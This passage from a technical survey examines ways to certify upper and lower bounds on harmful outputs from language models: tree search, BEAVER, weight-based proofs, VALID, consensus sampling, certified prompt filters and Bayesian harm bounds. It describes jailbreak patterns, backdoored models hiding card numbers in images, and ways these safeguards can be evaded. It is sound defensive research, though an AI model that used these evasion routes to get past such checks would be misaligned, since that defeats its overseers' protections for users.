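| 4 | `echo` (0.15) | None | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 5 | `echo ~` (0.10) | `echo ~` (0.10), harmless | 0.17 | 0.42 |

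The unresolved mass is now 0.25, in five pieces of 0.06 or less. Two are finished replies (the empty reply and a bare `echo`), so the testers can judge them without running the model again. Doing so would lower the upper bound to 0.34. The other three are unfinished replies that the testers would have to expand.

### Searching for harmful branches

Searching the most likely replies first is a poor way to find a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million, so Nazeri and colleagues steer the search of the same tree towards harmful replies. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt, all written by an unrestricted model, and calculate the difference between the average activations that the two groups produce. An opening scores higher if it is more probable and if its activations point in the same direction as this difference.

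The search repeatedly expands the opening with the highest score and shows its most likely continuations to the judge. When the judge flags one, the search adds that continuation's probability to the lower bound and stops exploring that branch. The search uses half of its computing budget for this and the other half to extend the most promising openings, adding the most likely token each time, until they become harmful or reach 128 tokens.

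The lower bound is valid even if the guide is wrong, because the guide only affects which branches the search explores. Every probability in the sum comes from the target model, every label comes from the judge, and the branches don't overlap. A bad guide wastes model runs and leaves the lower bound too low, possibly at zero.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and the judge flagged any reply that named one of three acids. The search and random sampling each had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. At temperature 0.8, with the choice limited to the ten most likely tokens at each step, the search proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 5.95 × 10⁻⁷. Random sampling produced about 73 short replies, none of them harmful, so its lower bound was zero and its 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound was 0.049, about 80,000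 times the search's lower bound. The search proved that the model can produce the flagged text, but it did not lower the upper bound, which came entirely from random sampling.

The certificate applies only at the given temperature and with the ten-token limit. Limiting the choice of tokens normally means rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which makes the remaining replies more likely than they are without the limit. A lower bound computed with the limit may therefore be false for the same model without it.

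When harm is common, random sampling gives much better lower bounds than the guided search. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B and a question about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the judge flagged 10% of the replies sampled at temperature 1 with a 20-token limit. Sampling gave a lower bound of 2.7%, and the guided search gave 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The model can probably give the flagged answer in an enormous number of wordings, and the search adds up the probabilities of only those it has reached. The judge was also crude, flagging any mention of Scapy, a general-purpose networking package, even after a warning that hacking is illegal.

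### Clearing the likeliest replies first

BEAVER, the verifier built by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes both upper and lower bounds. It stores the openings it has explored in a token trie, a tree in which replies with the same beginning share a path. At each step it expands the most likely unresolved opening, and it stops when no unresolved opening has a probability above a chosen tolerance.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that builds the tree one model run at a time can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs than BEAVER. Any such method has to expand every opening whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. Another method could still narrow the gap between the bounds faster. Suppose one opening has probability 0.5 and thousands of continuations, and another has probability 0.4 and always ends at the next token. BEAVER expands the more probable opening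 first and resolves nothing, whereas expanding the other would resolve 0.4 of the probability. The gap can also stay large after BEAVER reaches the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.001, a thousand unresolved openings with probabilities just below it add up to almost 1.

The experiments cover leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language, with 300 prompts for each. Every prompt combines an ordinary benchmark request with a system prompt that pushes the model to misbehave. A prompt counts as "safe" if the probability of an acceptable reply is at least 0.9, so up to 10% of the replies to it can be harmful. The toxicity results below are harm probabilities, calculated by subtracting the paper's bounds from 1.

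| Model | Prompts proved safe (harm at most 10%) | Prompts proved risky (harm above 10%) | Undecided | Average bounds on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 142 | 54 | 104 | 0.09–0.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | 74 | 93 | 133 | 0.21–0.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 281 | 18 | 0.68–0.97 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 279 | 20 | 0.76–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 262 | 38 | 0.61–1.00 |

These are upper bounds, which guided search cannot provide, but they are weak. Even for Qwen3-4B, the bound on the probability of toxic text is almost a third for the average prompt.

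The 300 prompts are a random sample from a larger set of combinations, so they also support statements about the whole set. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts and 27% of the code prompts are risky for each model. For toxicity, the share is at least 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B and 83% to 90% for the other three. The upper ends of the paper's intervals limit only the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky, because they leave out the undecided prompts.

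A valid upper bound has to count the undecided prompts as risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, 158 of the 300 prompts then count as risky, and the same statistical method gives an upper bound of about 58% on the true share of risky prompts. The upper bounds on harm probability average 32% across the sample. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 7 percentage points for 300 prompts, so with 95% confidence the average harm probability over the whole set is at most about 39%.

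Wadhwa and colleagues object that a lower bound on harm can never prove a prompt safe. They built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' guided search and ran it on 50 prompts per task with the same budget as BEAVER. On toxicity, guided search proved 6 prompts risky for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER proved 8 and 47. Guided search could not prove any prompt safe. The comparison favours BEAVER, because proving a prompt risky required a harm probability above 10%, and guided search is meant for much rarer harm. With the tolerance of 0.001 used for toxicity, BEAVER would normally stop long before reaching a reply with a one-in-a-million probability.

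### Why the cost grows with length

Exact bounds work best when the model has few plausible replies. On the email task, which asks only for an address and has a 16-token limit, BEAVER needed about 16 model runs per prompt for Qwen3-4B and placed the average harm probability between 0.483 and 0.487. The code and toxicity tasks had a 32-token limit, and the unresolved probability mass was often above 20%.

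The number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. If the model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, there are 65,536 replies of 16 tokens and 4.3 billion of 32 tokens. Because these replies are all equally likely, clearing 90% of the probability means judging 90% of them. The number grows more slowly when the text is more predictable, but the growth is still exponential. With the equivalent of 1.2 equally likely choices per token, there are about 340 typical replies of 32 tokens, 14 billion of 128 tokens and 4 × 10³⁹ of 500 tokens.

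Wadhwa and colleagues measured the cost of greater precision on Qwen3-4B.

| Tolerance | Code: model runs per prompt | Code: unresolved mass | Toxicity: model runs per prompt | Toxicity: unresolved mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

On the code task, each row takes about five times as many model runs as the one before and removes less than 40% of the remaining unresolved mass. If both trends continued, lowering the unresolved mass to one in a million would take roughly 10²² runs for a single prompt.

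Counting harmful replies in a random sample takes much less computation, for testers who can accept a small chance of error. The 4,068 runs in the last row would be enough to generate 127 random replies of 32 tokens, and if none of them were toxic, the upper bound on harm would be 2.3% with 95% confidence. BEAVER left 95 of the 300 toxicity prompts undecided with the same amount of computation. The paper compares BEAVER with a sampling method that also adds up the probabilities of distinct replies and gains nothing from seeing the same reply twice, not with a Clopper–Pearson bound. It reports that BEAVER proves 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as that method does.

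BEAVER also discards very unlikely tokens to keep the tree manageable. It adds their probability to the unresolved mass, so the bounds remain valid. In the main toxicity experiments, the discarded probability averaged 1.8%, so with those settings the average upper bound on harm could not fall below 1.8%, even if every reply BEAVER examined were harmless.

BEAVER treats a reply as finished at 32 tokens, so its certificate doesn't cover later text, and a model that refuses for 32 tokens and then complies would pass. This pattern is realistic. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B how to rob a bank, one of the harmful replies they found gave more than 40 words of warning before describing methods.

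Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, are even harder to bound. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and bounded only the answer that follows each chain. In 49% of the chains where Qwen3-30B-Thinking drafted code that passed the judge, the final answer had more than a 10% chance of being insecure. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line. The bounds are exact for each sampled chain, but any claim about the model's chains in general is statistical.

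Stricter decoding settings make the tree smaller. The main results are for temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, with the choice limited to at most 20 likely tokens, the number of undecided prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9 on code and from 104 to 21 on toxicity. A company that controls its own service can certify the settings it uses, but a developer that publishes its weights can't rely on such a certificate because users can choose other settings.

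The calculations are also slightly less exact in practice, because the software that serves a model returns slightly different probabilities each run. Repeating the same verification changed the verdict on three to six of the 300 prompts.

### Proofs from the weights

Exploring the tree gives a bound for one prompt at a time. A single bound that covers every prompt requires reasoning about how the model's weights turn any input into an output. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned.

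The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Subtracting the number from 1 gives an upper bound on the error rate over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The record of the calculation is part of the proof, so a program that does less work gives a shorter proof.

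| Proof | Calculation steps | Proven accuracy, on average | Upper bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Use the full explanation of the algorithm | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Use the full explanation with cruder approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 71.7% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It relies on how the models work: they attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Attention takes a weighted average, so if a model is right on every simplified version of an input, each with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the original. The third proof uses more detail about how the models work, such as the fact that attention to a number depends almost entirely on its size and grows about 3.4-fold when the number increases by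 one.

Shorter proofs give looser bounds because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. These mostly cancel out in the real model, but a proof that doesn't examine each one has to assume they combine in the most damaging way. Gross and colleagues found that when they approximated several matrices separately and multiplied the results, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became vacuous. They expect the problem to get worse with more layers, which is a serious obstacle for models with dozens of layers.

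Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to 100 small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their program

1. builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly,
2. calculates how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the others in that network,
3. bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones,
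4. counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

The real network must be right on all the inputs counted in the last step. The program took a third as long as trying every input and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. For about half of the 100, it proved only that accuracy was at least 0%, although trying every input showed that the networks were almost perfectly accurate. Many of these networks did not work the way the explanation described. An explanation from earlier research gave a bound of 0% for every network. The method is now mainly a test of explanations, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it.

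Research on larger networks has proved narrower claims. Hadad, Katz and Bassan's *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds parts of vision networks that provably account for a behaviour. Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies the simpler, interpretable networks that researchers train to imitate a language model's layers. It proves upper bounds on how far these imitations can differ from the layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, when synonyms replace words in the input. Retraining one imitation with the proof in mind lowered its bound by about 90%.

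These bounds apply to single layers and don't directly bound harmful outputs. Ladner and Althoff report that current tools can't yet verify a full language model. They propose to verify each layer separately and then join the proofs, which requires every possible output of one layer to fall within the input range verified for the next. At the layer they examined most closely, the verified range was about five times too small. A proof of harmlessness would also need a mathematical definition of harm. Finding the largest of four numbers can be defined exactly, but harmful text is usually judged by another neural network, and the proof would have to include that network's weights.

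## Systems designed so that their harmful outputs are bounded

Adding up the probabilities of an unmodified model's replies gives a bound for only one prompt at a time, and the computation soon becomes unmanageable as replies get longer. Developers can instead design the system to guarantee a bound. The system compares how likely the main model and a second, trusted model are to write each output, and withholds outputs that the main model is far more likely to write.

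Let M(y | x) be the probability that the finished system gives the output y in reply to the prompt x, and S(y | x) the trusted model's probability of the same output. Suppose the design guarantees that M(y | x) ≤ c × S(y | x) for every prompt and every output, where c is a fixed multiple. Adding up both sides over the harmful outputs H gives

M(H | x) ≤ c × S(H | x).

If the trusted model's harm probability is at most one in a billion on every prompt and c is 100, the system's harm probability is at most one in 10 million on every prompt, including jailbreaks not yet invented. The inequality holds for any set of outputs, so developers need a judge only to establish the trusted model's harm probability, not while the system runs. The bound is useful if that probability is very small and c is not too large, but these two requirements conflict.

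### Near access-freeness

The idea comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), a paper on limiting the chance that a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. For each copyrighted work, the trusted model is one trained without that work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every work and every prompt, its probability of any output is at most 2ᵏ times the trusted model's. A model that has never seen a long text is extremely unlikely to write it, so this limit can be tiny even when 2ᵏ is large.

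Training a separate model for each work would be impractical, so the method splits the training data into two halves, with each work in only one half, and trains a model on each. For any given work, one of the two models has therefore never seen it. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose each model reproduces its own memorised text half the time and the two agree on everything else. The smaller probability is zero for both memorised texts, so the combined model never reproduces either, and the probability of everything else doubles. In general, the combined model's probability for any output is at most 1/Z times that of the model that never saw the work, where Z is the sum of the smaller probabilities over all outputs and measures how much the two models overlap.

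Another algorithm from Vyas and colleagues starts from a model trained on all the data. It draws an output from this model, discards it if the model gives it more than 2ᵏ times the probability that either of the models trained on half the data does, and repeats until an output passes. They tested the algorithm on an image generator whose training data included many copies of two images. With k = 500, it discarded 3.5% of the generator's images, and none of 2,000 images that passed was a copy.

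The multiple in that test was about 2⁵⁰¹, or 10¹⁵¹. Vyas and colleagues argue that the bound may still be informative, because a model that has not seen an image has an estimated chance of roughly 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰ of generating it exactly. That estimate covers only exact copies, whereas hazardous information can be expressed in countless ways. If a trusted model's total probability of explaining how to make a toxin is one in a billion, multiplying it by 10¹⁵¹ gives a bound far above 1, which rules nothing out.

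The multiples for text were much smaller. For two language models with 350 million parameters, the average was 0.228 bits per token, which is a multiple of 1.17. The combined model also predicted text slightly better than either original model. But the multiples compound with each token, so if every token had the average multiple, the multiple for a 100-token reply would be about 7 million.

The prompt can also weaken the bound, because the trusted model in this scheme sees it. If a user asks for a copy of a text and includes the text in the request, even a model that never trained on it will comply. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user supplied the text. For harmful outputs the gap is serious, because if a jailbreak works on the trusted model, S(H | x) is close to 1 for that prompt and the bound is vacuous.

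In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that near access-freeness can fail even for copyright. In one construction, a user who describes only the ideas of a work always gets the work back word for word. This happens because the multiple 1/Z depends on the prompt, and for this prompt the bound on it is too large to be useful. A certificate for the worst prompt therefore needs a single multiple that applies to all prompts.

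A small multiple for each reply does not prevent copying either. Cohen constructs models whose every reply is within k bits of pure noise, for any k above zero, yet a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct the whole training set with more than 99% probability. The same could happen with hazardous information. The chance that at least one of n replies is harmful is at most n times the bound for one reply, but this does not cover a user who assembles n harmless-looking fragments. If the multiple for one reply is c, the multiple for all n replies together is cⁿ, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 replies even when c is only 2.

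### VALID and the guide that never sees the prompt

Emde and colleagues developed an algorithm called VALID that removes the prompt from the trusted model's input. VALID is meant for services with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot for health questions, and the forbidden outputs are coherent replies on other subjects. The trusted model, which they call the guide, is a small language model trained only on text from the permitted domain. It gives each reply y a probability G(y) that doesn't depend on the prompt, so a jailbreak can't change it.

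Let L(y | x) be the general model's probability of the reply and N the reply's length in tokens. As Emde and colleagues set it out, the algorithm

1. draws a reply y from the general model,
2. returns it if log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) is at most k × N,
3. otherwise draws again, up to T times in all,
4. declines to answer if it has rejected all T replies.

The system M then satisfies, for every prompt x,

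M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The bound holds because, on any one try, the system returns y only if the general model draws it and the rule accepts it. The model draws y with probability L(y | x). If the rule accepts y for this prompt, that probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). If the rule rejects y, the system never returns it. Over T tries, the chance of returning y is therefore at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

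For example, suppose the general model gives each token of a ten-token reply a probability of 0.1, and k is 2, which allows a factor of 4 per token. If the reply is on topic and the guide gives each token 0.05, the ratio is 2 per token and the rule accepts it. If the reply is off topic and the guide gives each token 0.01, the ratio is 10 per token and the rule rejects it. A prompt that raises the general model's probability to 1 for each token of the off-topic reply increases the ratio to 100, so the rule still rejects it. To get the reply accepted, an attacker needs a prompt that lowers the general model's probability to about 0.04 per token or less. With one try, the chance of receiving the reply is then at most 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

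Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the rule wrongly rejected 10% of the permitted test replies. In each domain, at least 95% of the off-topic test replies had an upper bound below 10⁻¹⁰ on their probability under any prompt. The medical test used Llama-3-8B as the general model and a guide with 184 million parameters. Its median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the general model's probability of giving the same reply to an ordinary prompt.

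A domain certificate has to hold for every off-topic reply in the test set, so the reply with the loosest bound determines it. Keeping every bound at or below 10⁻⁵ in the medical test meant rejecting about 15% of permitted replies. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about biomedical research, a question counted as correct only if the general model chose the right answer and the rule would have accepted the benchmark's own written answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

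The guide was trained on PubMedQA's training data, so this benchmark favours it. On medical and related questions from MMLU, a general test of knowledge, the score was 37.1% with a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing about the worst reply, and 14.1% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute these results to differences between the two sets of questions, and expect that training the guide on questions like MMLU's would help.

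More tries also reduce unnecessary refusals. In the medical test, raising T from 1 to 5 roughly halved the share of permitted requests that the system wrongly refused when k was above 2. The upper bound became only five times looser.

### From one forbidden reply to all of them

These certificates limit the probability of each forbidden reply separately, and only for the replies in a finite test set. They do not bound the chance that the system gives any forbidden reply at all. That would require summing the individual bounds over all forbidden replies, which Emde and colleagues consider intractable. In the medical test, the off-topic replies were answers to general-knowledge questions on subjects such as geography. The researchers removed answers that could also have been medical and concentrated on replies of at least ten tokens.

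The sum does have a simple form. Let F_N be the set of forbidden replies with exactly N tokens. Adding up VALID's bound over this set gives

M(F_N | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(F_N),

where G(F_N) is the total probability that the guide itself writes a forbidden reply of that length. For the medical test, Emde and colleagues report that the rule separates permitted from off-topic replies best at k = 5.35. For a 100-token reply and a single try, the multiple is then 2⁵³⁵, or about 10¹⁶¹. To certify that forbidden 100-token replies have a total probability of at most one in a million, someone would have to show that the guide's probability of writing one is below 10⁻¹⁶⁷. The proof requires logarithms to base 2. If the threshold of 5.35 is in natural logarithms, which most software uses by default, the multiple is e⁵³⁵, or about 10²³².

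The upper bound for each forbidden answer can be tiny even when the bound for the whole set is too large to be useful. Suppose that, at each of the 100 steps, 25 different tokens would continue a forbidden answer, and the guide gives each of them a probability of 0.1%. With k = 5.35, any one such answer has an upper bound of about 10⁻¹³⁹. But there are about 10¹⁴⁰ such answers, and their bounds add up to about 7, which is useless as a bound because a probability is never more than 1. With ten possible tokens at each step, the total would be about 10⁻³⁹. The bound for the whole set therefore depends on how much probability the guide gives to all forbidden continuations together, which a test set of individual replies does not measure.

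A multiple that stays the same however long the reply is would make the guide's probability much easier to check.

| Rule | Reply length | Multiple (one try) | Guide's forbidden probability needed for a one-in-a-million bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.35 bits per token | 10 tokens | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻²² |
| 5.35 bits per token | 100 tokens | 10¹⁶¹ | 10⁻¹⁶⁷ |
| Fixed multiple of 100 | Any | 100 | 10⁻⁸ |

In the last row, developers could draw 300 million replies from the guide and have a judge check them. If none were forbidden, the 3/n rule would put the guide's probability of giving a forbidden reply below 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence. Because the guide never sees a prompt, this one sample would bound the system's harm probability for even the worst prompt, which sampling from the system itself can't do.

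This rule would greatly narrow the range of answers the system could give. A good answer depends on the question, so the general model, which has read it, is far more likely to write that answer than a trusted model that hasn't. If the ratio between their probabilities is only 2 per token, as in the on-topic example above, it reaches 10³⁰ after 100 tokens, and a fixed multiple of 100 would reject the answer. The rule could work for a service that chooses among 100 approved replies. The trusted model would give each reply a probability of 1%, so the general model could choose any of them with certainty without exceeding the multiple. For free-form answers, developers have to let the multiple grow with length or let the trusted model read the prompt. If it reads the prompt, its probability of producing harmful output has to be small for every prompt an attacker might try.

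*Anchored Decoding* (2026), another method for copyright, divides a fixed budget K for the whole reply among its tokens. At each step it chooses the next-token probabilities closest to those of a more capable but riskier model, while keeping their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a safe model's probabilities within that step's budget. This divergence is an *average* of log ratios, whereas VALID's rule limits the log ratio for every reply.

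The difference is large when harm is rare. If the safe model's harm probability is s and the system's is p, a budget of K bits guarantees only that

p × log₂(p/s) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − s)) ≤ K.

With s at one in a million and K at one bit, p can be as high as 6.8%. If the one-bit limit applied to every reply instead of the average, p could be at most two in a million. Vyas and colleagues prove that an average limit gives nearly as strong a bound if the log ratio rarely strays far from its average, but the bound then increases by the probability that it does. To certify a bound of one in a million, developers would have to show that this probability is also below one in a million.

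### What the guide cannot recognise

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that VALID's guide can't detect whether a reply suits the question. For example, a tax chatbot's guide might accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often someone should shower, because it is a sensible answer about filing a tax report. The researchers suggest training the general model to repeat the subject of the question in its replies, which would let the guide detect the change of topic.

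The guide may also fail to distinguish sentences with similar wording but opposite meanings. Emde and colleagues conclude that VALID can keep a model on topic but probably can't align it, in the sense of making its on-topic answers good. This limitation matters for hazardous capabilities because a medical guide that assigns reasonably high probabilities to text about drug doses and infections may do the same for text about a fatal dose or a way to make an infection spread. The method is best suited to hazards unrelated to the service's purpose, such as bomb instructions from a health chatbot.

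An attacker might ask the general model to begin its reply with a string that has a very high probability under the guide, and then continue with forbidden content. Emde and colleagues reply that the attacker sees only whether the system answers, not the guide's probabilities, and that a guide with no training on bombs is extremely unlikely to assign much probability to coherent instructions for building one. The theorem covers every prompt without relying on either argument. But if the combined text has a high probability under the guide, the upper bound for that text is loose, and a test set without such texts would not reveal the problem.

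The system also has to sample up to T replies and run the guide on each. The guide is much smaller than the general model, so running it adds little computation. Using the guide alone would take less computation, but it performs much worse. In a test with artificial sorting tasks, a small model trained only on the permitted task produced valid answers 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

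### Consensus sampling

VALID requires developers to know which model to trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that some models in a group are safe, and don't need to know which. They mainly address harm that no inspection of the output can reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a vulnerability planted in a long program. The models' probabilities may still expose such outputs, because a model that hid a message in a picture is far more likely to produce that exact picture than the others are.

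The algorithm takes k models, an assumed number s of safe ones and a maximum number of rounds R. (Here k is a number of models, not of bits.) In each round, it

1. picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it,
2. calculates the probability of that output under all k models,
3. returns the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest figures divided by the average of all k.

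If it has returned nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

With three models, two of them assumed safe, suppose an output has probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The two smallest average 0.025 and all three average 0.03, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 0.025/0.03, or about 83%. If a malicious model gives an output a probability of 0.5 and the other two each give it one in a billion, the algorithm accepts it with a probability of about six in a billion.

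Kalai and colleagues prove that, for every prompt and every set of harmful outputs, the system's harm probability is at most R times the average harm probability of the s safest models. R doesn't depend on the length of the output. In each round, the chance of returning a given output is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. That average can't exceed the output's average probability under the s safest models, and running R rounds multiplies the chance by at most R. If the s safest models each have a harm probability of at most one in a billion and R is 10, the system's is at most one in 100 million.

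The price is abstention, which depends on how much the safe models overlap. Their overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any of them gives to that output. If more than half of the k models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

(1 − overlap/s)^R.

For three models, two of them safe, with an overlap of 0.2, this is 0.9^R, which is 35% after 10 rounds and 0.5% after 50. Without a safe majority, the bound on harm still holds, but the unsafe models may be able to force the system to abstain.

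Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap of ordinary language models can shrink exponentially as outputs get longer, because even good models word things differently. If the overlap in the example were 10⁻⁵, guaranteeing an answer at least half the time would take about 140,000 rounds. The multiple would also be 140,000, so safe models with a harm probability of one in a billion would guarantee only that the probability of harm is at most 1.4 in 10,000. They prove that no other method does better on both abstention and worst-case risk, so a cleverer sampling rule can't avoid this problem. They suggest using the method for short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas, or training models to stay close to a common distribution.

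The image experiment tests consensus sampling in a favourable case. Two of the three sources sampled normally from the same image model, Janus-Pro-7B, so they overlapped completely. The third hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would have returned a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few prompts, the 95% interval for the rate of unsafe pictures still extends to 12%, so the theorem is much stronger evidence than the experiment.

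The theorem doesn't help if all the models share a flaw. If a jailbreak works on every model, the safest s models have an average harm probability close to 1 on that prompt, and the bound is vacuous. Kalai and colleagues point out that such universal jailbreaks are common, so they expect the method to be better at stopping backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) than jailbreaks. With five models, three of them assumed safe, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least three. Models that learned the same insecure coding habit from the same public code would all give it a high probability, and the algorithm would count their agreement as evidence of safety. To get an upper bound on harm, developers would therefore still need evidence from some other method that s of the models are safe on the worst prompt.

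Repeated use weakens the protection, as it does for near access-freeness. Kalai and colleagues prove that an unsafe model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits through one output, where R is the number of rounds. With three rounds the limit is two bits, so a 67-bit card number could, in the worst case, leak across 34 outputs.

### Filters that withstand small changes to a prompt

Unlike the methods above, which compare output probabilities, certified filters work on the prompt. If a certified filter blocks a harmful request, it is guaranteed to still block that request after an attacker makes certain small changes to it. Emde and colleagues contrast these guarantees, which hold only near a particular input, with their own certificates, which hold for all inputs.

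Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, erase-and-check, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). Many jailbreaks of that period added a string of meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so the method detects altered requests at least as often as the filter detects the originals.

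The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a 100-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens, the method must check 166,751 versions. Each version also adds another chance of a false alarm. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, the method could block as many as 21% of harmless prompts.

Randomized smoothing replaces the exhaustive search with random noise. In a simple version, the system makes many copies of the prompt, hides each token in each copy with a probability of 90%, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags most of the copies. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. The noise hides all of the replaced tokens with probability 0.9^d, and the copy is then identical to one made from the original request. If the filter flags a share g of the copies of the original, it must flag at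 least

g − (1 − 0.9^d)

of the copies of the altered prompt. Even if g is 100%, this stays above half for at most six replaced tokens, and if g is 90%, for at most four. The filter also has to recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its words. Hiding fewer tokens would make that easier but would certify fewer changes. And because the system estimates the shares from random copies, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

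These guarantees cover a narrow range of attacks. An ordinary paraphrase can change nearly every token, and a jailbreak that places a request inside a story can add hundreds. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording alone could greatly raise the probability of a harmful reply. A certificate for six replaced tokens would not cover most such rewordings.

The certificate also depends on the filter's accuracy. If the filter misses 5% of harmful requests in their original form, erase-and-check guarantees nothing about those requests or any altered version of them. If the model answers every request the filter misses, the probability of harm could be 5% over a distribution of harmful requests and would be 100% for the worst prompt. A prompt filter also does not protect against harmful replies to harmless requests, such as code with a vulnerability that a user wanted for an ordinary purpose.

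## Bounds on harm from a Bayesian posterior

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the chance that an action has harmful consequences, which a bound on a model's output does not cover. Their system keeps a set of rival explanations of how the world works, gives each one a probability, and checks every action before an agent takes it. The system blocks an action if the chance of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible explanation.

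If one of the explanations is correct but nobody knows which, the highest risk that any of them predicts is at least as high as the risk the correct one predicts. A majority vote among the explanations would fail if the correct one were in the minority. Real explanations are not equally credible, so the system has to decide which ones to include.

### Average risk and cautious risk

Each explanation starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior probability:

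posterior of an explanation ∝ its prior × the probability it gave to the observed data.

Suppose three explanations remain, and each gives some proposed action a different chance of harm.

| Explanation | Posterior | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |

The products add up to 0.0077, the average chance of harm. A system that blocks actions with an average risk above 1% would allow this one. If C is correct, the true risk is 65 times the average.

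The cautious alternative takes the highest chance of harm among the plausible explanations. Bengio and colleagues rank the explanations from highest to lowest posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those ranked above it. The posterior divided by this sum is 1 for A, 0.09/0.99 or about 0.091 for B, and 0.01 for C.

| Cut-off α | Explanations kept | Cautious maximum |
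|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | A, B | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | A, B, C | 0.5 |

The reported risk varies by a factor of 500 with the cut-off, so the theory has to say which cut-offs are safe.

### The two guarantees

The first result covers independent observations from a fixed source. It assumes that the set of possible explanations is countable, that no two predict the same data, and that the true one has a prior above zero. The true explanation then eventually has the highest posterior and keeps it. From that point on, the system can pick the explanation with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm, and the chance of harm under that explanation is at least as high as the true chance.

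The proof takes one line. Let w* and h* be the posterior and chance of harm of the true explanation, and w and h those of the one picked. Since w* ≥ w and the picked product is the largest,

w* × h ≥ w × h ≥ w* × h*,

and dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*. In the example, the rule picks C and reports 0.5. But the theorem doesn't say how many observations are enough, so nobody can tell from the posteriors alone whether the guarantee has started.

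An agent's own actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. The second result does not require independent data and holds from the first observation. If the true explanation has prior probability P and the cut-off α is below δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious maximum is at or above the true chance of harm at every time and for every action.

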